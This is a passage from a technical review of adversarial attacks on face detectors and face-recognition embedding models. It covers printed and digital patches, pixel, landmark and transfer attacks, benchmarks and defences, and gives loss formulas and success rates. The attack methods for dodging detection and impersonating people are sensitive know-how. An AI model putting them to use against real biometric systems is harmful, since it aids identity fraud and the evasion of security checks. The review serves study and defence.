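That explains why the patch can resemble a face, but not why the resemblance helps hide the real one. A likely reason is how SLN was trained. Its developers labelled an anchor as background if its IoU with a real face was below 0.4, even if a small face lay inside it. The detector therefore learned to give low scores to large anchors that contain a much smaller face. A face-like patch on the forehead may make the anchors around the real face look like these. Yang's group did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that ordinary face photographs hid more faces than noise did.

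### Hiding the face without adding false boxes

An attacker who wants the detector to report no face at all must also keep the patch's score below the threshold. Yang and colleagues first tried Patch-Score, which attacks every anchor with a score above 0.5. These include anchors on the patch, but also some on the background that have little to do with hiding the face.

They then tried two ways of concentrating on the anchors that matter. Patch-Score-Focal gives more weight to anchors with higher scores:

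$$L(P)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i^{2}\log S_i$$

The factor $S_i^2$ is 0.90 for an anchor with a score of 0.95, but only 0.30 for one with a score of 0.55. Patch-Combination uses the simpler loss again, but only includes anchors that score above 0.5 and have an IoU above 0.3 with either the real face or the patch.

On the easy subset, recall was 25.5% with Patch-Score, 23.1% with Patch-Score-Focal and 20.6% with Patch-Combination. Precision stayed above 98% for all three, so the detector rarely classified the patches as faces. Even with Patch-Combination, the detector still found about one easy face in five, compared with about one in 37 with the face-like patch. Hiding a face completely is evidently harder than making the detector find a false one. These methods also stop attacking an anchor once its score falls to 0.5, so an attacker has no reason to expect them to work against a system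 with a lower threshold.

Average precision, a common summary score for detectors, would have been misleading here because it depends on how the boxes rank against each other, not on the detection threshold. Suppose a patch lowers the score of every real face from 0.999 to 0.9 while the background stays at 0.1. The ranking and the average precision stay the same, but a detector with a threshold of 0.99 no longer reports any face. Conversely, the false boxes from a face-like patch lower average precision even when the detector still finds the real face.

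Shrinking the patch made the attack much weaker. Recall was 20.6% with the full-size Patch-Combination patch, 35.4% when it was shrunk to 90% of its original size, 46.7% at 80%, and 62.5% at 60%. If the percentages refer to width, the smallest patch covered about 9% of the face's box. Cutting away half of the face-like patch also weakened the attack, and the detector found between 31% and 47% of the easy faces, depending on which half the researchers removed.

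### Transfer to another detector

A universal patch works on many faces, but its effect may still depend on the detector the attacker used to compute it. Yang and colleagues computed face-like patches on SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, three general detector designs they trained to find faces, and tested the patches on SLN. SLN's recall on the easy subset was 29.9% with the SSD patch, 28.7% with the RetinaNet patch and 3.8% with the Faster R-CNN patch.

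The last figure overstates how well the patch transfers, because this version of Faster R-CNN used SLN as its region proposal network, so the attacker had computed the patch partly on the target itself. The other two results, for the SSD and RetinaNet patches, are a fairer test, but one of the three unoptimised face photographs reduced SLN's recall almost exactly as far, to 30.2%. The experiment doesn't show that an attacker without SLN's weights gains anything from the optimisation beyond a picture that looks like a face.

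### Printed patches on real faces

Yang's group pasted its patches into digital images. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues printed theirs in greyscale on an ordinary printer and attached them either to a medical mask or directly to the cheeks. Their attack targets only P-Net, MTCNN's first network.

To account for the shape of the face, they photographed a person wearing a printed grid and worked out how a flat rectangle would appear on the curved surface. They then optimised the patches on photographs with different head positions and lighting, using expectation over transformation. Including every size at which MTCNN examines a picture would have taken too much computing power, so they used only three, around the one that contributed most to detection. The complete loss was

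$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{3}L_{clf,i}+\alpha L_{TV}+\beta L_{BLK}$$

The first term lowers the face score at the three sizes. $L_{TV}$ penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes the pattern smoother. $L_{BLK}$ penalises dark areas, so the patch looks less odd on a mask.

The team recorded videos close to the camera, at medium range and far away, and averaged the results over 1,000 frames for each setting of MTCNN's size steps. MTCNN missed the face much more often when the person wore the patches, whether the patches were on the mask or on the cheeks. The paper presents the rates only as a plot and does not give the distances in metres. It also does not describe a test with plain printed patches, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from covering the cheeks. The researchers acknowledged that, unlike Yang's universal patches, theirs did not work well on people who were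 not in the training photographs.

Ma and colleagues returned to printed cheek patches in 2025, with a better control and without access to the detectors they wanted to fool. They computed each patch on three public detectors, MTCNN, PyramidBox and FaceBoxes, and tried to change which parts of the picture these networks relied on. A method called Grad-CAM gives an approximate map of those parts. If $A^r$ is one of the network's internal feature maps and $y$ its highest face score, the heat map is

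$$H=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_r w_r A^r\Big)$$

where $w_r$ is the average gradient of $y$ with respect to the values in $A^r$, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. On an ordinary photograph, the heat map is brightest over the face. Ma's group averaged the maps of the three detectors and changed the patch to make the average map as even as possible, so that no region stood out.

This attack is more similar to gradient-based attacks than the paper's contrast with them suggests. Grad-CAM uses gradients to compute the map, and the researchers also used a gradient method to update the patch. The difference is in the quantity they optimised. Using several detectors also helped, as it had for small pixel changes. At 60 cm from the camera, going from one public detector to two raised the success rate by 40%, and adding the third raised it by a further 12%.

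The researchers compared bare faces, faces with randomly patterned patches and faces with adversarial patches in a study with 17 participants. Ten random patterns failed to hide a face, which is good evidence that covering the cheeks was not enough. The adversarial patches worked against the camera apps of a Windows laptop and four phones, a photo editor, the payment app Alipay and a surveillance camera that also measured temperature. The paper highlights a success rate of 97.5% at 60 cm in tests on the research detectors Light-DSFD and Yoloface, which used 200 photographs at each distance.

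In the video tests, the patches hid the face in most frames, but less reliably as the person moved away from the camera. The detector found the face in 3 of 575 frames (0.5%) at 30 cm, 11 of 645 (1.7%) at 60 cm and 19 of 352 (5.4%) at 90 cm. Without patches, it found the face in all 647 frames. Even 90 cm is only roughly arm's length, and a street camera is usually several metres away. Ma and colleagues suggest that the pattern on the patches becomes less clear with distance, and that some detectors blur it further by shrinking the picture.

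The team also measured confidence scores on six newer detectors that it had not used to compute the patches, including RetinaFace and SCRFD. The patches generally lowered the scores, but YOLO8Face and DBFace partly resisted them in bright light. A lower score may still be above the operator's threshold, so these results are weaker evidence than the video counts. The main patches measured 5 by 6 cm, and their effect fell sharply when the team reduced the width to 4 or 3 cm. Black-and-white patterns worked better than coloured ones, probably because lighting and cameras alter printed colours.

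The benefit to the wearer depends on the system. If Alipay detects no face, the user cannot pay. The surveillance camera's temperature sensor stopped working when the detector missed the face, and a guard watching the readings might notice. Ma's group also reports subverting face unlocking on three of the four phones. Since the patches hide a face, the phones presumably failed to detect their user's face rather than unlocking for a stranger.

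### Patches in the background

A patch placed on the face for privacy also hides part of the face from other people. *Enhancing Remote Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Detectors with Tiling and Scaling* describes an attempt from late 2024 to avoid this by placing the patch outside the face. "Remote" refers to this placement, not to the distance from the camera, which the researchers did not measure. They worked on digital images and had video calls and press conferences in mind.

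A small patch in the corner of a picture has little influence on a face detector. The detector has to find tiny faces, so it relies on small areas of the picture and mostly ignores what is further away. The researchers separated the person from the background and tiled the entire background with copies of one patch, so that part of a tile would be next to the face wherever it was. They scaled each tile to 5.58 times the area of the largest face, which makes it about 2.4 times as wide if the shapes are similar.

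Their loss was meant to move the detector's boxes instead of removing them. It targets boxes whose IoU with the real face is between 0.3 and 0.6, and is supposed to raise their confidence so that misplaced boxes replace the correct one. (As printed, the formula would lower it, because minimising $-\log(1-p)$ makes the confidence $p$ smaller. A sign is probably wrong.)

The researchers tested MTCNN, S3FD and RetinaFace on two datasets. CASIA Gait B shows people walking indoors, mostly with small faces, and FaceForensics++ has large frontal faces from online videos. The table shows how many faces each detector still found, out of 3,000 in CASIA Gait B and 3,315 in FaceForensics++.

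| Images tested | Images used to compute the patch | MTCNN | S3FD | RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA Gait B | CASIA Gait B | 513 | 1,967 | 1,947 |
| CASIA Gait B | FaceForensics++ | 512 | 1,993 | 1,968 |
| FaceForensics++ | FaceForensics++ | 3,132 | 3,227 | 3,147 |
| FaceForensics++ | CASIA Gait B | 3,135 | 3,226 | 3,147 |

The attack hid about a third of the small faces from S3FD and RetinaFace, but at most about 5% of the large ones from any detector. S3FD still found about 99% of the faces in both collections under two older patch attacks, which were designed for general object detectors and placed at random positions. However, one of these older attacks added more than 38,000 false boxes to the CASIA Gait B images.

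The patch may not have caused MTCNN's low count on CASIA Gait B. The researchers used S3FD's results on the original images as the correct answers, and did not report how many of those faces MTCNN finds without a patch. They also did not test a background of unoptimised tiles. Patches computed on different collections gave nearly identical counts, which the researchers took as a sign that the patches transfer well, but replacing the background with any busy pattern could also have produced this result. They noted that the loss was often zero early in the optimisation, which would have provided little signal for improving the patch. S3FD added only seven false boxes on CASIA Gait B while missing 1,033 faces, so most of the boxes had disappeared rather than moved as intended.

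### Patches aimed at other detectors

Reviews of this research sometimes include attacks that did not target face detectors. Singh and colleagues list two such attacks. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) made a patch that hides a whole person from YOLOv2, a general object detector. Hoory and colleagues (2020) attacked object detectors with a screen that switches between patches as the camera's position changes.

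Neither attack shows that a face detector would miss a face. A face detector usually searches the whole picture on its own, so hiding a person's body from another network would hide the face only if the system looked for faces solely inside the boxes drawn around detected people. Person detectors are still a common target. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), for example, uses full knowledge of one person detector to compute patches that are expected to work on others.

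The patches made by Yang's group are plainly visible, as the group itself writes, and each covers a quarter of the box around the face. Singh and his co-authors also describe these patches as imperceptible to humans, which is wrong. Their visibility matters when judging the threat, because a guard at a gate would notice such a patch at once, while no one may be watching the picture from a street camera.

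### Defences and the attacks they answer

Most defences against patches protect general object detectors, and there seems to be no published test of one on a face detector. Ma and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no well-known face detection system was designed to blur or remove patches on faces. We therefore have to judge how well the existing defences would work on face detectors from what they assume about the patch.

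Some defences find the patch and remove it before detection. *IAP* (2025), a paper on making patches less visible, describes several. Segment and Complete trains a network to mark the patch's pixels. PatchZero also looks for the patch pixel by pixel, then blanks it out. Another method looks for areas of high entropy, where the pixel values are unusually irregular, and fills them in with a second network. These defences suit patches that stand out from their surroundings. The smoothness penalty that Kaziakhmedov's and Ma's groups used could make their patches harder to find by entropy, although nobody has tested this.

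Even removing a patch perfectly would not restore the part of the face it covered. If a blank area lowers the detector's recall about as much as random noise does, PatchZero could at best return SLN to a recall of about 55% in Yang's test, well short of the original 73.4%. Ma's group proposes, but did not try, rebuilding the covered skin with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, while preserving the person's identity. This might help the detector find the face, but the embedding model would then receive a face with partly invented cheeks, which could cause false matches.

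Adversarial YOLO, a 2021 defence cited in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026), teaches a detector to recognise patches that hide people, like the one by Thys and his co-authors. The same idea might work well against a universal patch, because every attacker would wear the same pattern. The detector would have less to learn from patches computed separately for each person, like those of Ma's group.

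Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. DetectorGuard, which *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) includes, offers one for object detectors against patches that hide objects. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng et al., 2025) points out that such guarantees require strict assumptions, including limits on the size and number of patches, which two large patches on the cheeks could easily exceed. It also reports that attackers who take the defence into account can often get past defences without a guarantee, though those with complex or random components held up relatively well.

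Ma and colleagues also suggest degrading the picture slightly before detection, training detectors on faces with patches, and adding depth or infrared sensors. They have evidence only for the depth sensor. Their patches failed against the iPhone's unlocking function, which projects infrared dots onto the face to measure its shape. The same phone's camera app, which used the ordinary picture, did not detect the patched faces.

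## Pixel attacks on an embedding model with known weights

A classifier assigns each image a label from a fixed list, so an attacker causes an error by making a wrong label score higher than the right one. An embedding model outputs a vector instead of a label, and its training data usually didn't include the people enrolled in the system. The attacker therefore needs a reference photograph, and has to alter the face image so that its vector moves away from or towards the photograph's vector.

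Let $f$ be the embedding model, $x$ the photograph the attacker alters, $x_r$ another photograph of the attacker and $x_t$ a photograph of the target. With a limit of $\epsilon$ on each colour value, dodging means solving

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(x_r)\big)$$

and impersonation means solving

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(x_t)\big)$$

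An attacker who knows the weights can solve either problem with projected gradient descent.

In an invented example, the match threshold is 0.30, and the attacker's unaltered photograph has a similarity of 0.70 to their own enrolled photograph and 0.05 to the target's. A dodging attack lowers the 0.70 to 0.12, and the system no longer recognises the attacker. An impersonation attack raises the 0.05 to 0.41, and the system accepts the attacker as the target. But the impersonation loss does not include the attacker's own enrolled photograph, so the similarity to it might still be 0.52, and the system would then match the altered picture with both people.

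A dodging attack has no gradient to follow at the start if the attacker uses the photograph they are altering as its own reference, because the similarity is then at its maximum of 1, where the gradient is zero. The attacker needs to make a small random change to the photograph first, or use a second photograph as the reference.

### Attacks on deep features

The idea of steering a network's internal vector came from work on ordinary objects. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source picture $x_s$ and an unrelated guide picture $x_g$, and looked for a picture close to the source that produced nearly the same numbers as the guide inside the network:

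$$\min_{x'}\ \|f_k(x')-f_k(x_g)\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x_s\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Here $f_k$ is the output of layer $k$, and $\epsilon$ was usually 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. Although the formula contains no label, the attack also changed the labels the network assigned. In a test on 100 random pairs, the network gave the altered picture the guide's label in 95 cases and the source's label in none.

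In 71% of the pairs, the altered picture and the guide had exactly the same three nearest neighbours among other pictures of the guide's class. The attack had moved the vector well into the guide's neighbourhood, not just over a boundary between labels. This is the more relevant result for face recognition, because a matcher measures distances between vectors and an impersonator needs this kind of movement. However, the experiment used no faces and no face detector.

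*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) applied the idea to faces with a faster method, layerwise origin-target synthesis (LOTS). At each step, LOTS computes the gradient of the squared distance between the current vector and the target's, then divides it by its largest absolute value. If three pixel values had gradients of 0.004, 0.001 and −0.002 (invented figures), LOTS would change them by 1, 0.25 and 0.5 levels, each in the direction that reduces the distance. The sign method would change all three by the same amount. LOTS sets no limit on the total change, but it stops when the picture matches the target or after 500 steps. LOTS is still in use. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of image classifiers and face recognition models, describes it as a way to move one face's vector towards another's.

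Rozsa and his co-authors tested the attack on VGG Face, a network trained on photographs of 2,622 people. For each person, they averaged the vectors of up to 50 photographs into a template. They then took one photograph of each of 12 people, six from the training data and six not, and tried to alter it to match each template except the person's own. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, the attack made the photographs of the six people outside the training data match all 2,622 templates, whether the system measured straight-line or cosine distance. When the same network was used as a classifier, about 1.6% of the attempts failed, and the changes were generally a little more visible. The researchers concluded that systems using deep features are easier to attack than the classifier.

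Part of that difference arises because an attack on the classifier succeeds only if the target ranks above 2,621 other people, while an attack on the matcher only needs the target's score to exceed the threshold. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, an unaltered photograph compared with 2,622 templates would match two or three strangers on average. A stricter threshold would require a larger move. The researchers expected LOTS to achieve this too, but were unsure whether the changes would remain hard to see.

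The researchers cropped the outsiders' photographs by hand and gave them directly to the network. The perfect success rate therefore applies to an embedding model that receives exactly the crop the attacker prepared.

### Distortions that need no weights

An attacker can disturb an embedding model without knowing its weights. In *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Goswami, Ratha and colleagues drew thin black lines across whole photographs, or flipped one of the three most significant bits in randomly chosen pixels. Flipping the top bit changes a brightness value by 128. They also masked the eyes, the forehead and brows, or the beard area, using landmarks from the Dlib software library to locate them.

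Goswami's group tested the distortions on four neural networks and a commercial matcher that did not use deep learning. The table shows the percentage of genuine pairs each system accepted at a false accept rate of 1% on PaSC, a collection of snapshots.

| System | Original | Black lines | Flipped bits | Eyes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial matcher | 40.3 | 24.3 | 19.1 | 0 |
| OpenFace | 39.4 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 6.5 |
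| VGG-Face | 54.3 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 8.8 |
| LightCNN | 60.1 | 24.6 | 29.5 | 24.4 |
| L-CSSE | 61.2 | 43.1 | 36.9 | 39.1 |

The paper's main claim is that the distortions degraded neural networks more than the older commercial matcher. For the black lines, this is clearly true of VGG-Face, which lost 51 points (the paper's text gives 28.1, which is the loss on the other dataset), but barely true of L-CSSE, which lost 18 points, compared with the commercial matcher's 16. With the eyes covered, the commercial matcher did worst of all. PaSC was also difficult before any distortion, since all five systems rejected at least 38% of genuine pairs.

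The acceptance threshold must have risen in the test with black lines. The researchers distorted half of the photographs at random, which left about a quarter of the pairs untouched. At the original threshold, VGG-Face should have accepted 54.3% of the untouched pairs, or nearly 14% of all pairs, but it accepted only 3.2% of all pairs. The network probably produces similar embeddings for different people with black lines across their faces, so keeping false accepts at 1% requires a stricter threshold. An operator who kept the original threshold would see fewer rejected genuine pairs and more false accepts than the table implies.

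Goswami and colleagues also report that these simple distortions reduced VGG-Face's accuracy about as much as two computed attacks, DeepFool and a universal perturbation. An attack on the embedding could still be more powerful than black lines, because DeepFool searches for the smallest change that switches a classifier's label, and that change may not move the embedding vector far.

The researchers ran the detector and landmark software before adding the face masks, and the paper does not describe running it again afterwards. In a full pipeline, a black band across the eyes might spoil the alignment or stop the detector from finding the face. The commercial matcher's score of zero could come from such a failure inside the product.

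### Moving landmarks instead of changing colours

Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Geometrically-Perturbed Adversarial Faces*, changed the shape of the face and left its colours alone. Their method finds 68 landmarks, calculates how the network's loss would respond if each landmark moved, and shifts the landmarks in the direction that raises the loss. It then warps the photograph smoothly so that the facial features follow. If $P$ holds the original landmark positions and $P'$ the new ones, the attacker maximises

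$$J\big(g(T(P,P',x)),c\big)-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|p'_i-p_i\|^2$$

$T$ is the warp, $g$ the network, $c$ the correct identity and $J$ the classification loss. The second term penalises large shifts of the $k$ landmarks.

Such a change can be hard to notice and still exceed any small limit on changes to colour values. If the edge of a dark eyebrow moves by one pixel, a colour value there might jump from 60 to 180 (invented figures), although the viewer sees only an eyebrow in a slightly different place.

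Shifting landmarks independently can distort the face, so a second version of the attack moves and scales them in five groups: the jaw, each eye with its eyebrow, the nose and the mouth. The first version changed the predicted identity in 99.86% of attempts and took 0.13 seconds per face on average. The grouped version succeeded in 99.96% of attempts and took 0.25 seconds. An earlier method that moved every pixel separately succeeded in 99.18% but took 27 seconds. When the researchers restricted the grouped attack to a single region, it succeeded most often with the nose (89%) and least often with the jaw (49%).

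Dabouei's group attacked a FaceNet model, but used it as a classifier of 10,575 known people. An attack succeeded if the model chose a different person from that list. It is unclear how many of the altered faces would also have scored below a matcher's threshold when compared with another photograph of the same person.

Alignment would matter more here than for most pixel attacks, because both alignment and this attack use landmarks. If the attack moved all five alignment points by the same amount, the system would move them back. If it moved only the nose, by 5 pixels, the best-fitting shift would correct about 1 pixel and leave the nose about 4 pixels out of place. The paper reports no test in which a detector found and aligned the warped face again.

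The researchers had in mind someone who submits an altered photograph when registering with a system so that the system later fails to recognise them. That person controls the image file, so the digital setting is realistic, though an operator may still run a detector on the photograph.

### How small a change is enough

These studies used different models, thresholds and measures of success, so their figures are hard to compare. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark for testing many embedding models in the same way. It covers 15 ordinary models, nine models with defences and two commercial services. The attacks include the single-step sign method, two iterative versions of it (one with momentum), and an attack by Carlini and Wagner.

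The last of these needed a new loss, because the original works on a classifier's scores for each label. For dodging, the RobFR team minimised

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\,\max\big(\tau-D(x',x_r),\,0\big)$$

where $D$ is the squared distance between the two vectors and $\tau$ the threshold above which the system treats them as different people. Once the distance passes $\tau$, the second term is zero, and the attacker only has to make the change smaller.

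The main tests used pairs of photographs from LFW, a standard collection. MTCNN detected and aligned the faces, and the team cropped them to 112 by 112 pixels before computing any attack. For each pair, the software searched for the smallest limit at which the attack succeeded. The table gives the median limit, on the scale from 0 to 255, for six of the models under the iterative sign attack with 20 steps.

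| Model | Accuracy on LFW (%) | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | 98.2 | 1.06 | 0.92 |
| FaceNet | 99.2 | 1.17 | 1.31 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 99.5 | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| ArcFace | 99.5 | 1.53 | 1.20 |
| Softmax-IR | 99.6 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| CosFace-IR | 99.7 | 1.78 | 1.09 |

Changes of less than two levels defeated each of the 15 models in at least half of the pairs. (An ordinary image file stores whole levels, so an attacker would have to round a change of 0.77 to 0 or 1.) The attack by Croft and colleagues described earlier allowed changes of up to 8 levels, so the differences between these models matter little against an attacker who has the weights and controls the crop.

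Under this attack, impersonation needed a smaller change than dodging for 14 of the 15 models, although the RobFR paper's discussion calls impersonation harder. The thresholds help explain this. The team chose each threshold to give the best accuracy on LFW, and ArcFace's corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.284. The similarity between two strangers typically starts near zero, so an impersonator has to raise it by about 0.28. To dodge a match that starts at 0.70, as in the example above, an attacker has to lower the similarity by more than 0.41. A stricter threshold would narrow this difference or reverse it.

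The paper also concludes that a model's architecture affects its robustness more than its training loss does. Its figures support this for dodging but not for impersonation. For dodging, the median limit ranged from 1.17 to 1.78 among the eight models with different architectures and the same loss, but only from 1.41 to 1.78 among the five with different losses and the same architecture. For impersonation, it ranged from 0.77 to 1.09 across architectures and from 0.92 to 1.41 across losses. The team's advice to choose a larger network therefore has less support where impersonation is the main concern.

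### Adversarial training and its cost

The defence that helped most in RobFR was adversarial training. At each training step, the software first computes the pixel changes that raise the model's loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures:

$$\min_{\omega,W}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\omega(x_i+\eta_i),y_i,W\big)$$

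Here $\omega$ stands for the embedding model's weights, $W$ for the final layer with one vector per training identity, and $\eta_i$ for the change to picture $i$. The team trained on CASIA-WebFace, which has about half a million photographs, using nine attack steps per picture and limiting each change to 8 levels. These attacks try to change the label of a known person. The later tests compare pairs of people from a different collection, so protection against label changes had to carry over to comparisons of embedding vectors.

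It did so to a large extent, as the medians for the same attack show.

| Defence | Accuracy on LFW (%) | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 99.6 | 2.77 | 2.23 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4 | 4.56 | 4.77 |
| Standard adversarial training | 91.3 | 10.34 | 10.23 |
| TRADES, a variant | 91.0 | 10.59 | 10.30 |
| Adversarial training with ArcFace's loss | 87.7 | 9.89 | 11.42 |

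Without a defence, an attacker could succeed on more than half of the pairs by changing pixels by at most 2 levels. With standard adversarial training, the attacker failed on more than half of the pairs at a limit of 8 levels but succeeded on more than half at 11.

Adversarial training made the model much less accurate. On LFW's standard test of 6,000 pairs, half of them genuine, the ordinary model with ArcFace's loss and the IResNet50 architecture made about 18 errors (99.7% accuracy), while the adversarially trained model with the same loss made about 740. Both figures use the best threshold for each model, and a system that must keep false accepts very low would probably reject many more genuine users after adversarial training. These results date from 2020 and come from a fairly small training collection, so the loss of accuracy may differ with the larger collections that developers also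 use.

Random resizing and padding reduced accuracy by almost nothing and gave roughly half as much protection. That protection may be less reliable, because an attacker could average the gradients over many random sizes, as in expectation over transformation. The paper does not describe a test of this attack.

Adversarial training also protects best against the kind of change the model saw in training. The RobFR models trained on attacks that limited the change to each colour value. Fooling them took a larger median change than fooling the ordinary Softmax-IR model: six or seven times as large with the attack in the table, but only about three times as large with an attack that limited the overall size of the change. Dabouei and colleagues found a larger gap in 2018. After three kinds of adversarial training, the single-step sign attack fooled their classifier in only 16% to 19% of attempts,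 but moving individual landmarks still worked in 54% to 56% and moving groups of them in 62% to 67%. An operator who tests a defended model only with small colour changes could easily overestimate its robustness.

### Why an impersonator may still match their own photograph

A face matcher compares a picture with each reference separately, so one picture can match two people. An attack that makes a picture match the target may therefore leave it matching the attacker too, which can't happen with a classifier that chooses only one label. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, call pictures that match two people multi-identity samples and report finding them even among unaltered photographs.

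If the attacker's and target's vectors both have length 1 and are at right angles, their similarity is 0. The threshold is again 0.30, which corresponds to an angle of about 72.5 degrees. The picture's vector starts at the attacker's, and the attack turns it straight towards the target's.

| Angle turned | Similarity to attacker | Similarity to target | System matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | attacker |
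| 20° | 0.94 | 0.34 | both |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | both |
| 80° | 0.17 | 0.98 | target |

Impersonation succeeds after 17.5 degrees, but dodging only after 72.5. Everywhere between these angles, the system matches the picture with both people. More generally, if $a$ and $b$ are the two people's vectors and $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1, some vector matches both whenever

$$\cos(a,b)\ge 2t^2-1$$

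For $t=0.30$ the right-hand side is −0.82, and two different people's vectors are rarely that far apart. If the vectors were at right angles, the overlap would disappear only at a threshold above 0.71. The four thresholds mentioned earlier, which Parlayıcı and colleagues calibrated, are all below 0.5.

An attacker who knows the weights can keep turning the vector until it no longer matches their own photograph. The same picture usually turns the vector less on a model they don't know. If a turn of 80 degrees on the known model became 25 degrees on an unknown one (these numbers are also invented), the picture would still pass as the target but would also match the attacker.

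Zhou's group made impersonation examples with seven existing attacks and measured how often they also dodged. The attacks changed no colour value by more than 10 levels, and the false accept rate was 0.1%. When the attack used the weights of the model under test, the dodging rate was above 90% for most combinations of attack and model, although the rate was only 52.4% for one attack on LFW. On unknown models, the dodging rate on LFW never exceeded 18.2%.

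In one comparison, most pictures that impersonated the target still matched the attacker. Examples computed on a small model, MobileFace, impersonated the target in an average of 25.6% of attempts on two unknown models. They dodged, meaning they no longer matched the attacker, in 2.2% of attempts on one model and 18.2% on the other, an average of 10.2%. Even if every picture that dodged had also impersonated the target, about 60% of the successful impersonations would still have matched the attacker.

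These dodging rates may be lower than a real system would give. Zhou and colleagues define dodging as no longer matching the photograph the attacker started from, so the similarity starts at 1. A gate would hold a photograph of the attacker taken on another day, so the similarity would start lower. RobFR used two different photographs for its dodging tests. In the main text, Zhou and colleagues do not say whether the faces were already cropped and aligned, and they describe no detection step, so their results apply only to the embedding models.

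An attacker can try to achieve both impersonation and dodging by adding their losses, but the best pixel changes for one goal are not always the best for the other. Zhou's group first optimised the combined loss, then removed the smallest pixel changes, which contributed least, and used the freed pixels mainly for dodging. Compared with the original MobileFace examples, this raised the dodging rates on the two unknown models from 2.2% to 7.3% and from 18.2% to 36.4%. The average impersonation rate stayed about the same, at 26.6%.

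*Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) extends the idea to two lists of people, those the picture should match and those it should not. The researchers altered a photograph of Albert Einstein to match one randomly chosen person in ten trials and to avoid matching one in ten others, and succeeded every time. They warn that such a picture may also match people on neither list.

An altered picture may still match the attacker, and how much this matters depends on the task. A passport gate compares the traveller only with the photograph in the passport, so a match with the attacker's own record has no effect there. If the attack turned the picture's embedding 20 degrees toward the target, a search of a gallery containing both people would return the attacker first, with a similarity of 0.94, and the target well behind at 0.34.

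## Attacks on embedding models whose weights are unknown

An attacker who has an embedding model's weights and controls the crop succeeds almost every time. Operators rarely publish those weights, so an outsider has to either work out the pixel changes on a surrogate model and transfer them to the target, or use a query attack, which means sending altered pictures to the target and using its outputs to adjust the changes.

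For nearly all the success rates below, researchers gave the same prepared crop to the surrogate and the target, so the rates measure transfer between embedding models. Some of that success may come from the shared resizing rather than from similarity between the networks. To test transfer between pipelines, researchers must submit a photograph to a system that detects, aligns and resizes the face with its own software.

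### Moving the vector instead of the label

An attacker who has the surrogate's final training layer could try to change the label the surrogate predicts instead of the vector it produces. Zhong and Deng (2020) compared the two approaches in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*. They trained one architecture, ResNet-50, on four face datasets, then tried to make each of 100 people match each of 100 others, for 10,000 pairs. The attacks changed no colour value by more than 10 levels, and each target model's threshold corresponded to a false accept rate of 0.1%.

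The iterative label attack succeeded in 11% of attempts and the iterative vector attack in 28%, averaged over the twelve combinations of surrogate and target. Zhong and Deng suggest that label attacks transfer poorly because models have many labels, none of them correct for the attacked people, while the vector spaces of different models have more in common. Taking many steps also helped, as a single-step version of the vector attack averaged only 13%. Earlier work on ordinary image classifiers had found that iterative attacks transferred worse than single-step ones.

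Success rates varied widely around the averages. The vector attack succeeded in 66% of attempts when the surrogate was trained on VGGFace2 and the target on CASIA-WebFace, but in only 7% when the two models were swapped.

### Momentum and random transformations

An adversarial example may rely on quirks of the surrogate that the target does not share, much as a model may overfit its training pictures. Most ways of improving transfer therefore resemble methods that help a model generalize to new pictures.

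One of them is momentum. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues introduced the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) for ordinary classifiers in 2018. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the distance between the altered picture's vector and the target's, the version for impersonation is

$$g_{k+1}=\mu g_k+\frac{\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x_k)}{\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x_k)\|},\qquad x_{k+1}=\Pi\big(x_k-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{k+1})\big)$$

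The division puts the gradients of all steps on the same scale, and $\mu$ sets how much of the running total $g$ carries over to the next step. Zhong and Deng set $\mu$ to 1, which keeps all of it. Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel value in three successive steps are 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3. Without momentum, the value moves down, then up, then down. With momentum, the running totals are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, so the value moves down every time, despite a brief reversal in the gradient that may have been peculiar to the surrogate.

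Cihang Xie and colleagues introduced another method, input diversity. Before calculating each gradient, the attacker randomly resizes and pads the picture, so the perturbation cannot depend on one exact size and position. RobFR tested much the same operation as a defence. Zhong and Deng applied random shifts, rotations and scaling at every step. Adding momentum to the vector attack raised its average success rate from 28% to 39%, and adding the random transformations as well raised it to 79%.

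### Varying the surrogate

An attacker can also compute the changes on several surrogates at once. For $K$ models with normalised vectors $F_k$ and weights $w_k$ that add up to 1, an ensemble attack on the target photograph $x_t$ minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\big\|F_k(x')-F_k(x_t)\big\|_2$$

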